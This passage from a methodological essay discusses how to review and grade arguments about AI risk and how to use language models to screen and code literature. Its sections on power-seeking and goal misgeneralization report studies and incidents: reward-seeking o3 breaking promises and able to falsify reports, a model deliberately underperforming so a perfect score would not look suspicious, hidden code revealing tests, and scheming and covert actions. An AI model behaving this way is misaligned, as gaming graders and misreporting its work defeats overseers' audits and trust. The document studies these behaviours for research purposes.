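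Reviewers can also have people from both sides grade the arguments. *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) reports three studies in which people with more intellectual humility and similar traits showed a stronger myside bias but judged the arguments for their own side more accurately. This is weak evidence because the source is a brief conference abstract. If the finding holds up, a thoughtful sympathiser may be good at separating a camp's strong arguments from its weak ones, and an opponent is still useful for catching grades that are too generous overall.

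### Grading the premises about power-seeking in 2023

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, separately graded the premises of a threat model in which capable AI systems develop goals that differ from what people intended, seek power to achieve them, and end up disempowering humanity. Hadshar examined the steps about misaligned goals and power-seeking, using published literature, interviews with six AI researchers, and a new database of experimental evidence that drew on existing collections of examples.

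| Premise | Evidence in 2023 | Hadshar's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming: systems will meet the letter of the goal they were given and miss its purpose | More than 70 examples, mostly in games and simulations but some in real use | Strong, though no example had been catastrophic |
| Goal misgeneralization: systems will learn a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it later | A few demonstrations, none in deployed systems | Speculative |
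| Power-seeking: systems with the wrong goals will seek power to achieve them | Instrumental convergence, several mathematical proofs and some toy experiments, but no convincing real case | Strong conceptual case, weak experimental evidence |

A healthcare screening system from 2019 is one example of specification gaming in real use. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care as a substitute for how ill they were. Black patients' care cost less because they had worse access to it, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

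Separate grades are much more informative than one grade for the whole argument. They show that the evidence in 2023 was good for the mildest claim and thin for the more alarming ones, and what kind of work might change each grade. For instance, a clear case of goal misgeneralization in a real system would have mattered, while more examples of specification gaming would hardly have made a difference.

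Hadshar interviewed no sceptics, because resources were limited and researchers on existential risk would know the evidence best. Leaving sceptics out does not seem to have inflated the grades for experimental evidence. Most interviewees called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative, and several said experiments made up only a small part of their reasons for concern. The strong grade for the conceptual case is more doubtful, because Thorstad later objected to the leading defences of instrumental convergence, and a sceptical interviewee might have raised the same objection in 2023.

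### What later experiments add to one premise

Goal misgeneralization is a good premise to update, because Hadshar gave specific reasons for calling the evidence weak. In the standard demonstration, trainers rewarded an agent for reaching cheese in a maze, and during training they always put the cheese in the top right corner. When they later moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway. Hadshar objected that such examples came from artificial demonstrations, sometimes with very crude differences between training and testing. Nobody could look inside a system to see which goal it had learned, if any, and no example had caused real-world harm.

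Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, address some of these objections. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether a model tries to do what its developers want or whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, the two aims produce the same behaviour, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. (Where the grader rewards the wrong thing, pursuing its approval is closer to specification gaming.)

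They separated the two aims by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and internal memos, saying that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy read documents that swapped these preferences. If the copies behave differently, and each does what its documents said the grader rewards, then beliefs about the grader are influencing the model's behaviour. The documents had to give the grader and another authority opposing preferences because models in early trials assumed that if one authority wanted something, the others did too.

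The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run, before any safety training. In the best-known test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per case.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
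|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In both conditions, the late version mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards, even when that meant being honest against the leadership's supposed wishes. It had already broken promises close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do this, but they showed that a belief about the grader could almost stop it.

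The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators, and on harmless questions of coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while how it chose between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the late version was just better at learning from the documents.

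Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they had set, by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, but the method itself may also lean towards the grader. A constant lean would exaggerate the absolute results but would not explain why the gap in o3 grew. In another check, they used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, this training had raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points on one feature of coding style. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

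Set against Hadshar's objections, the result looks like this.

| Objection in 2023 | What the study adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Examples come from artificial demonstrations | The model comes from a commercial company's training run | It was one run, without safety training, and the tasks were short |
| Nobody can tell which goal a system has learned | Changing beliefs about the grader changed behaviour | The model may want approval for itself or as a means to something else |
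| No example has caused harm in the world | Nothing | Whether such models would cause serious harm once deployed |

Other reports suggest that o3 is not a special case. A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo in 2025 found covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. Højmark and colleagues collect several incidents from 2026. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model on that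 type of test. Monitors of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

These reports are better evidence that such behaviour happens than of how often it happens. Anthropic warns that the frequencies from its audits are rough, because its researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing. It adds that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. Many of the incidents also involve cheating on a task, which is mainly specification gaming.

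"Speculative" is no longer a fair grade for the premise that models can learn an aim that matches the intended one only while the grader also matches it. Researchers have now seen strong signs of this in the training of a leading model. Hadshar's wording of the premise also requires the aims to differ after deployment, and the evidence for that is weaker. The grade for power-seeking should change less. A model that takes the answers to a test without permission gains access that the designers did not intend, but this is much less than seeking lasting control over people. The new evidence bears mostly on Carlsmith's premise about how hard it is to build systems without power-seeking motives.

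The study also affects an opposing reason, Leike's optimism, which relies largely on automated audits of Anthropic's models. If a model is honest because it believes honesty earns a good grade, it will do well in an audit however it would behave elsewhere, so a good result is closer to the 51% case in the earlier example than to the 83% case. How far this applies to Anthropic's finished models is uncertain, because Højmark and colleagues studied another company's model before its safety training. A reviewer should still record the link so that readers do not count the audits and the reward-seeking result as two unrelated findings.

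### A premise that experiments do not settle

In the debate about moral status, many arguments that AI systems could be conscious depend on the premise that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Philosophers call this view computational functionalism. Opponents hold that consciousness requires something more, perhaps a living body.

Researchers could adapt the o3 experiment by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward it for claiming to have feelings, and another that graders reward it for denying them. If each copy said what it had been taught would earn the reward, nobody should trust such statements as testimony. But this result wouldn't make the premise any more or less likely. A functionalist could still look for consciousness in the model's internal processing, and an opponent would have rejected the model's claims even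 if they had never changed.

Reviewers can still appraise a conceptual premise such as functionalism by working out what else it commits people to. In principle, a large team of people with pencils and paper could carry out the same computations as an AI system, so a functionalist has to accept that the team as a whole might be conscious, or explain how it differs from the AI system. An opponent of functionalism has to say what living bodies contribute that a machine could not. Mertz considers the appropriateness of moral premises an excellent topic for rational debate, and the same is true of conceptual premises.

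Grading a premise "strong" or "weak" would mostly reflect the grader's philosophy, so it would be more useful to report how the conclusion depends on the premise. Suppose reviewers estimate a 20% chance that a certain system is conscious if functionalism is true, and no chance if it is false. A reader who thinks functionalism is 50% likely to be true gets 10%, and one who is 90% confident in it gets 18%. The reviewers would not have to choose between these results, but they would need to defend the 20%, which depends on which computations matter for consciousness and on what the system does.

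### Conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest can make weak reasons prominent, so Sofaer and Strech want reviewers to find ways of identifying these conflicts. Reviewers of the AI debates will find them on every side.

Employees of AI companies have an interest in their products seeming safe. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study of o3 and did most of the training for it. The result is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible than an equally strong result in the company's favour, though the same finding about a finished product would have been more awkward for the company. Apollo has a different interest, since its work is testing models and the paper ends by urging companies to audit theirs thoroughly for reward-seeking.

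Researchers who depend on AI safety grants have an interest in the problem seeming serious and unsolved. People who have built a career on it may share that interest, whoever pays them. Hadshar's interviewees all worked on existential risk, yet most of them called the evidence at least somewhat speculative. Their judgment deserves some extra weight because it weakens the case for their own subject.

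Critics have interests too, just as Barnett and colleagues had an interest in defending their own work. Researchers who study present harms from AI may compete with safety researchers for grants and officials' attention, and so benefit if existential risk seems far-fetched. Even when no money is involved, anyone who has defended a position in public for years will find it embarrassing to give up.

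These interests don't show that an argument is wrong, and anyone can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises. Interests matter more when readers have to take an author's word for something. Outsiders can repeat the experiments on gpt-oss-120b because its weights are public, but they cannot get the saved versions of o3. Authors may also choose which results to release. Suppose half of a company's experiments turn out well for it, and it publishes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Three-quarters of its published results will then be favourable, even if every one of them is accurate.

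### What a review should disclose

Mertz suggests that any method of appraisal should answer six questions. A review of the arguments about alignment difficulty could answer them like this.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What do reviewers appraise? | Each premise, and each step from premises to conclusion |
| Which kinds of text? | Papers, books, company documents and forum posts, by the same tests |
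| At what stage? | After recording every reason, so that a low grade removes nothing from the list |
| By which criteria? | Validity for deductive steps, experiments and records for factual premises, and further implications for conceptual or moral ones |
| Through what process? | Two people with opposed views grade separately, discuss their differences and publish any that remain |
| Who does it? | People who can analyse arguments, working with people who understand the experiments |

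Grading this way would be slow. If a review found 200 narrow types of reason and two graders each spent two hours on every type, grading alone would take 800 hours of work. A team could save time by grading only the premises that support many arguments or that divide the camps most, provided it explained how it chose them.

The review should also give readers what they need to discount its judgements:

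- the employers, funders and financial stakes of the authors it includes, as far as reviewers can find them
- the same information about the reviewers
- the probability that each grader gave to the main conclusions before starting
- which results outsiders can repeat and which they have to take on trust
- the date of each grade and the evidence that would change it

Reviewers seldom publish their starting probabilities, but if they did, readers could check directly for bias. If the sceptical grader gives every pessimistic premise a low grade and the worried grader gives every one a high grade, readers learn little beyond what they already knew about the graders. They learn more from a premise that both grade highly or both grade poorly.

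## Keeping a review current and using AI to write it

Dating each grade shows readers how old the judgement is, but someone still has to revise it. The list of reasons also starts to go out of date on the day of the search, which may be long before publication. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched Scopus and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024 for frameworks that classify AI risks. They released a first version that August, but the journal version dates from March 2026, 23 months after the search. Other reviews of the AI debates have had similar delays.

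| Review | Search | Published | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, on AI safety research | Up to 1 November 2023 | 2025 | Kasirzadeh published a new threat model, the accumulative one |
| Slattery and colleagues, on AI risks | 4 April 2024 | March 2026 (journal version) | OpenAI and Apollo found covert actions in several leading models |
| Bareis and colleagues, on existential risk | September 2024 | 2026 | AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

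The last of these events matters because Bareis and colleagues examine how authors predict the timing of advanced AI.

In a living review, reviewers repeat the search at set intervals and publish each update. If they search every *T* months and take *L* months to publish the results, then on a random day the latest published search will be on average *L* + *T*/2 months old. For example, if they search every three months and take one month to publish, the average is 2.5 months.

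### Two catalogues of AI risks

Slattery and colleagues call their MIT AI Risk Repository a living database. It began with 777 risks from 43 frameworks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history since then, and the journal version gives the latest exact total.

| Version | Date | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | About 1,070 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | Over 1,600 |
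| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

Other people's accounts of the repository give outdated figures. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (June 2025) still gives the launch figures, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (August 2025) says that the repository "currently lists 967 risks". Even the announcement of version 4 gives the new total near the top and the old one further down. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, now has a page where it asks AI assistants to check its figures before quoting them. Anyone who cites a living review should give the version and its date.

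The updates relied on recommendations instead of repeating the original search. From May 2024 to December 2025, people recommended 122 documents to Slattery and colleagues, who accepted 31. Experts had also suggested nine of the original 43, so 40 of the 74 documents came from recommendations. This method takes little work, and experts may hear of a new framework before a database lists it. But the review is likely to miss documents that nobody in the team's circle has noticed. The gap between versions also grew from four months to eight, and in August 2026 the latest update the initiative listed was from December 2025.

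A second catalogue is narrower. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) looked for threats that could affect whole societies or economies. They started with 1,781 documents, analysed 86, and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. They call the result a snapshot of the academic literature. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both catalogues, so any similarity between the two is weak evidence that the categories are right.

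Both works catalogue risks without weighing the arguments for expecting them. The repository has a category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. It describes the harm and some possible causes, but an official who wants to know whether this is likely won't find Carlsmith's six premises or Thorstad's objection to them. To be included, a document had to propose a classification of risks. This tends to exclude such objections, because someone who thinks a risk is imaginary has little reason to write a classification.

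Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. The MIT initiative asks experts about severity in a separate survey. The counts also don't show which risks matter. AI welfare appears in only two of the 74 documents, which shows that people who classify AI risks seldom think of it, but it could still be important.

### Updating a list of reasons

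The repository's version history lists only additions. This is acceptable for a list of risks, but reviewers of arguments also need rules for handling reasons that new evidence has made outdated. They could give each reason a status and change that status only in a numbered version, with a note explaining why.

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has made the observation that would count against the reason | Superhuman machines would end life on Earth |
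| Weakened | New evidence undermines part of the support for it | Good results in automated audits show that models are aligned |
| Overtaken | Evidence contradicts the claim as worded | AI is progressing too slowly to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 |
| Abandoned | An author has taken the opposite view | Yampolskiy's claim of 2013 that machines cannot feel pain |

The label "abandoned" should apply only to one author's use of a reason, since others may still hold it. An overtaken reason should stay on the list, marked as overtaken, because authors may go on using it and officials need to recognise it when they do. A reason should count as overtaken only if two graders with opposed views agree, so that a team cannot quietly retire the other side's best arguments. Conceptual reasons, such as those about functionalism, will rarely meet the test, and their status should change mainly when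 someone publishes a new objection or reply.

Updating the search need not take long. The three-year search on alignment difficulty sketched earlier might produce 10,000 records, or about 830 every three months. At a minute per record, two people who each screened all 830 would need about 14 hours apiece. Reading the included texts and coding their reasons would take far longer, and a small team might give up on updates or turn to language models at that stage.

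### Models that screen and extract

The most impressive results come from medicine. Christian Cao and colleagues built otto-SR, a workflow in which language models screen articles, extract data and judge risk of bias. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews and on 4,495 data points from seven. The figures below come from the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

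| Task | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles correctly included (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant articles correctly excluded (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points correctly extracted | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If 500 of the 10,000 records on alignment difficulty were relevant, then at these rates otto-SR would find about 484 of them and the human reviewers about 409. Each would also wrongly include about 200 irrelevant records.

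Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. The new data made the result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. The first version of the abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) described this as "superhuman performance" by models working autonomously, and said they had done about 12 work-years of work in two days. The speed is still remarkable, but the revised abstract drops the phrase "superhuman performance" and explains that two people checked the outputs behind the new analyses.

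Results outside medicine are much less encouraging. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared models' screening decisions with those of the original reviewers in 24 software engineering reviews. It measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Seven older models averaged 0.347, and eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.365.

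An invented example shows how low that is. If 120 of 1,000 records are relevant, a model that admits 200 records, 72 of them relevant, scores about 0.37 and misses 48 relevant records. Huotala and colleagues ran most of the newer models on a low reasoning setting to save money, so these scores may understate what the models can do. Scores also varied more between reviews than between models, so a team can't assume that a model that did well on someone else's review will do well on its own.

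In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on one large review of research about automating reviews. Telling the models both what to include and what to exclude improved screening scores by 28.8%. Combining the votes of several models identified every relevant paper in a test sample and cut the human workload by about 90%.

They then applied this method to the rest of their records and checked 500 of the 36,816 that the models had rejected. Only two of the 500, or 0.4%, were relevant. At that rate, the models would have missed about 147 relevant papers and found 1,819, a recall of about 93%. Because this estimate is based on only two errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%. Reviewers who use models to screen should report estimated recall as well as the error rate among rejected records.

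Zabaleta and Lin found that models performed much worse at extracting information from papers than at screening them. Models gave the correct year of publication 97% of the time, but their labels for a paper's computational approach had a Jaccard overlap of 0.37 with the researchers' labels (the number of labels on both lists divided by the number on at least one). The strongest models recovered only 30% of the evidence that papers gave about how well a method worked, and 25% of the limitations. A reason for or against a view is more like a limitation than a date, because authors can phrase it in many ways and put it anywhere in the text.

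### Models that code and reconstruct arguments

Language models code text better with a fixed scheme than when they have to invent one. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, describe an earlier study of medical education transcripts. When GPT-4o applied a human-written scheme, its average kappa with human coders was 0.71. When GPT-4 made up its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones and 42% were unreasonable. Reviewers should therefore draw up the types of reason themselves, which also leaves them responsible for whether the types are fair.

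Marston and colleagues tested 46 models on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Several were about as reliable as experienced human coders, but models varied in how well they recognised needs that people expressed indirectly or that fitted no category. The test may have been easier than real work, because a language model helped write the interviews. KoboToolbox, which ran the test, also offers AI-assisted coding, though it published the results for all 46 models.

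But agreement with people may be the wrong standard. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three people apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a model and a person. An education researcher then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. When the researcher preferred one coding in a pair from a person and a model, it was the person's only 51.5% of the time.

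This was one judge's opinion, and the average combines very different results. The judge tended to prefer human coding when a code depended on a purpose that the teacher had only implied. An author's attitude to a reason is often implied too, and human coders of arguments seem to make most of their mistakes when coding attitude. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore a warning for reviews of reasons, even though it comes from a different kind of text.

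The closest test to the ethics literature is a small one. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave 12 models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's answers that match the reference answers) with recall (the share of reference answers that it finds):

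F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. The test's format accounted for some of the lost points. For instance, a model could score zero for splitting one reference answer into two correct halves, and models often listed too many conclusions. Five models reached 0.65 to 0.68 when each was given the instructions that suited it best. There was no human comparison, so we don't know how well philosophers would do. One model had drafted all the reference arguments, and the grading model's marks agreed only moderately with a person's (kappa 0.52).

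Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, present a system that turns a text into a graph of premises and conclusions. It distinguishes attacks on a claim from "undercuts", which deny that a premise supports a conclusion. A map of threat models needs this kind of structure, but they tested the system on a textbook and standard datasets, not on the AI literature.

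Nobody appears to have tested a model on a complete review of reasons, so nobody knows how many of the reasons in a long forum post a model would find, how often it would misjudge which side an author takes, or whether it would keep the links between the steps of a threat model. Companies have released newer models since most of these tests, so the scores may understate what current models can do. But Huotala and colleagues found only a small gain from one generation to the next, so reviewers should measure any improvement before relying on it.

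### What can go wrong in summaries of the AI debates

A model that summarises a text may make its claims broader than the author did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested this on scientific papers in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, they examined almost 5,000 summaries by ten models and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. When they compared the models' summaries directly with people's, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models'. Odds differ from frequency, so if 20% of people's summaries contained a broad generalization, for example, about 55% of the models' would.

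Newer models tended to do worse in that test. One possible explanation is that models rate unqualified scientific claims more highly than laypeople do, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) found. In reviewing the alignment debate, a model could turn Leike's finding that additions to training data nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct by AI agents into "training eliminates misconduct". A reviewer would then record a much stronger reason for optimism than Leike gave.

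AI-written summaries may leave out rare reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that every model tested represented minority opinions less well than others when it summarised 1,000 opinions on a question. *DOCKET* (2026) found that models also covered a narrower range of points than people did when writing comments on proposed US regulations. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but only 16% of people's, and the models made almost no claims from personal experience. Reviewers can reduce the risk of losing rare reasons by having models extract reasons from one text at a time, so that a common reason in one text cannot displace a rare one in another.

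Models may also attribute reasons to authors who never gave them. When Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, the models' scores barely fell and often rose, apparently because the models had already learned these standard arguments. A model that codes an essay on robot rights could likewise record the usual argument instead of the one in the essay. Bryson's view would be easy to misreport in this way, since a model could record that she thinks machines can never have moral claims on people, although she accepts that they could.

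Reviewers can require a word-for-word quotation for every reason and have a simple program look for it in the saved text. This will catch invented quotations, but a person still has to check the attitude code, because an author may be describing an opponent's view in a real quotation.

Small changes to instructions can have large effects. Kierans and colleagues found that asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200. Telling models how many premises to look for helped most, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.510 to 0.662. Reviewers can't do this with a new text, because the number of reasons is part of what they want to find out. Asking a chatbot to avoid inaccuracies may not help either. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that people may assume this request will get them a more reliable summary, but that the findings "prove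 the opposite".

A model used to review the AI debates may also favour its maker, which is a party to them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably models responded to news stories about their own maker and about other companies, and found that some play down their maker's controversies. However, in *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence whether or not the post they were shown carried the name of their maker, OpenAI. Reviewers can run a similar test by replacing "Anthropic" with the name of an invented company in a sample of passages and checking whether the codes change.

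Moral status is harder to test. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that AI companies have strong incentives to train models to deny being conscious, whatever the truth. If so, training may also have influenced how the models treat arguments on the subject. Some evidence suggests that what a model says about its own mind affects its other answers. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that when models' internal activity was altered so that they claimed to be conscious, their answers to general survey questions became more like people's. Coding a philosopher's argument is a different task, and the effect there may be small. But a model that has learned to deny having feelings is an awkward choice as the only judge of whether Sebo or Suleyman accepts a given reason.

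### A check with several models and a human sample

Using models from several developers should reduce the influence of any one company. It may also catch errors, since models with similar overall accuracy often get different questions wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the items in standard tests.

Agreement between models is limited evidence that they are right. If three coders are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time. Huotala and colleagues point out that language models share much of their training data and so probably share errors. By the formula for repeated sources, five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent coders. In Liu and colleagues' study, when all five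 models assigned a code, people had assigned the same code in only 63% of cases, and 32% of the codes that people chose were not assigned by any model.

So reviewers also need a sample that people have coded without seeing the models' answers. For the review of alignment difficulty, a team could proceed as follows.

1. Pick 80 texts at random, 20 from each of the four camps in the search plan. Two people with opposed views on alignment code every reason in them, first separately and then together.
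2. Use 40 of the texts to improve the instructions for the models, and keep the other 40 for the test. Scores on texts that shaped the instructions will be too high.
3. Give the same instructions and full texts to models from at least three developers. Each model must return a quotation, a type, a direction and an attitude for every reason, and may answer "unclear".
4. Show the disagreements to a third person who does not know which codes came from people. The people may have missed something.
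5. Repeat the test with two rewordings of the instructions and with company names changed, and report how far the results move.

The team should report the results separately for each camp. Suppose the 40 test texts contain 100 reasons from each camp, and the models find 95 of those from forum writers, 92 from machine learning academics, 88 from AI ethics researchers and 65 from critics. Overall recall is 85%, but the finished review would leave out about a third of the critics' reasons. In that case, people rather than models should code the critics' texts.

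For the rest of the corpus, people would read every passage on which the models disagreed and a random sample of those on which the models agreed. If they checked 200 of 2,000 unanimous codes and found ten errors, they could expect about 100 errors in the whole set. They should also read some texts in which no model found a reason, because comparing the models will never reveal what they all missed.

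In a living review, the team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. Zabaleta and Lin prefer open-weight models partly because researchers can keep a copy and run it again, whereas a company can alter a hosted model without outsiders noticing. If a new model finds twice as many reasons for optimism as the old one, the literature may have changed, or the new model may be better at spotting them. Running both models on the same older texts would show how much of the increase came from the change of model.

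## How reviews of arguments are reported, named and used

Bioethicists have not agreed on a name for reviews of arguments. Nobile and colleagues list systematic reviews "of argument-based literature", "of reasons", "of normative literature" and "for normative evidence", along with "ethics syntheses". Birchley and Ives would not use the term "systematic review" for any of them.

### Whether the name misleads

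In medicine, calling a paper a systematic review means that the reviewers have appraised every study and combined the results into an answer. Reviewers of arguments usually leave out one of those steps or replace it with something different. Birchley and Ives argue that the people who most need a review come from outside the field, so these readers concentrate on the headline findings and are unlikely to notice the difference. An official who is used to clinical reviews may then treat a review of arguments as settling an ethical question.

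Birchley and Ives know of no compelling evidence that policymakers routinely read these reviews. Their best evidence is about other readers. An experienced methodologist tracked citations of one well-known ethics review and found that articles in bioethical, legal and clinical journals cited it as a sign of broad consensus, although bioethicists still disagreed about the issue. But, as Birchley and Ives admit, the reviewers themselves had claimed a consensus, so the articles might have cited the review in the same way whatever it was called.

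Instead, they want reviewers to select a wide range of sources by a stated method, which guards against the habit of looking for arguments one already likes. They also want reviewers to openly take a position on those arguments and defend it. An official worried about alignment could then read one review by someone who shares Leike's hopes and another by someone who shares Christiano's doubts.

Reviews from opposed standpoints already exist in the debate about catastrophic risk, and they show a weakness in this plan. The reviewers chose different arguments and sorted the same objections under different headings, so a reader of two such reviews may not find where they conflict. Such reviews would be easier to compare if they started from the same list of reasons, which the reviewers could draw up together and then evaluate separately.

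Not all researchers have kept the name "systematic review". *Social justice for adults with high body weight* acknowledges the critics but still calls itself a systematic review. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* is a narrative review, partly because its sources present arguments rather than test hypotheses. It still documents its search and selection rules, so reviewers can be open about their methods without using the name. The annual survey of technical AI safety calls itself a "shallow review", a name unlikely to suggest the authority of a clinical guideline.

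### Scoping reviews

Parsons and Johal, in *In defence of the bioethics scoping review*, propose another way out. A scoping review maps what people have written on a subject. The best-known method, which Hilary Arksey and Lisa O'Malley published in 2005, has six stages:

1. Set the question.
2. Search for relevant work.
3. Select what to include.
4. Chart the material, which means recording the same kinds of information about each text.
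5. Summarise and report the results.
6. Consult practitioners or members of the public (optional).

Reviewers may go back to an earlier stage as they learn more, and they may interpret the literature using a theory of their choice. They still search comprehensively and describe the search so that others can repeat it, but they leave out quality appraisal.

Parsons and Johal think it is right to leave this step out. In their view, there is no objective standard for the quality of an ethical argument, and reviewers who apply their own may exclude arguments they disagree with. They conclude that systematic reviews suit only empirical literature, and recommend scoping reviews for a mixture of experiments and arguments. The literature on alignment difficulty is such a mixture, since it includes the study of reward-seeking in o3 and arguments about machines that nobody has built.

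McDougall dismissed scoping reviews because their definition was unclear. Parsons and Johal reply that scoping reviews now have a manual and a version of the PRISMA checklist. The method has also become popular, with Google Scholar showing 161 citations of Arksey and O'Malley's paper on it in the first five years and more than 13,000 by October 2021.

The dispute is partly about terminology. A review of reasons also involves a comprehensive search and no appraisal, so by this definition it is hard to tell apart from a scoping review. The MIT catalogue of AI risks is also close to being one. Both papers come from the same centre at the University of Bristol and were funded by the same grant, and Parsons and Johal thank both Birchley and Ives for comments. The two sides' agreement that nobody can appraise ethical arguments objectively should therefore count for less than agreement between strangers.

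Parsons and Johal accept that a scoping review is too subjective to guide policy by itself, and suggest that reviewers say so in print for readers who don't know bioethics. An official who read a scoping review on alignment would learn which arguments exist and where the literature is thin, but would need a further analysis to decide which arguments to believe.

### A checklist for reporting

Readers need to know how reviewers did their work, whatever the reviewers call it. *Checklist for proper REporting of SystEmatic ReViews in Ethics (RESERVE)* (Kahrass, Gastmans and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 items, with a space beside each for reviewers to note where in the manuscript they deal with it. Ives is one of its seven authors. He and Birchley had objected to the name given to such reviews, but they had always supported openness about methods.

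The checklist took at least five years to develop. EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews* describes a plan to adapt PRISMA, with a first round of discussion in December 2018 and a workshop in 2019. The developers wanted comments from editors, researchers, clinicians, policymakers and people who write ethics guidelines. They released a draft called PRISMA-Ethics in 2021, and the final version came out in December 2023.

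*Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, the 2009 PRISMA statement, warns that its 27-item checklist is not a tool for measuring how good a review is. Reviewers can fully report a search that was biased. The same limit applies to RESERVE, and teams that follow it have made quite different choices.

| Review that follows RESERVE | A choice its authors made |
|---|---|
| *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* | To describe benefits as well as problems, and not to weigh them, because no accepted procedure exists |
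| *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* | To build the search around a problem, an intervention and an ethical issue, with no comparison or outcome |
| Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans, on conscientious objection | To rely on peer review for quality, and to class each article by its position |

RESERVE therefore does not settle the main disputes about method. It can still help with the gaps that Mertz and colleagues found in the 84 reviews they examined, most of which did not name the ethical approach behind the analysis.

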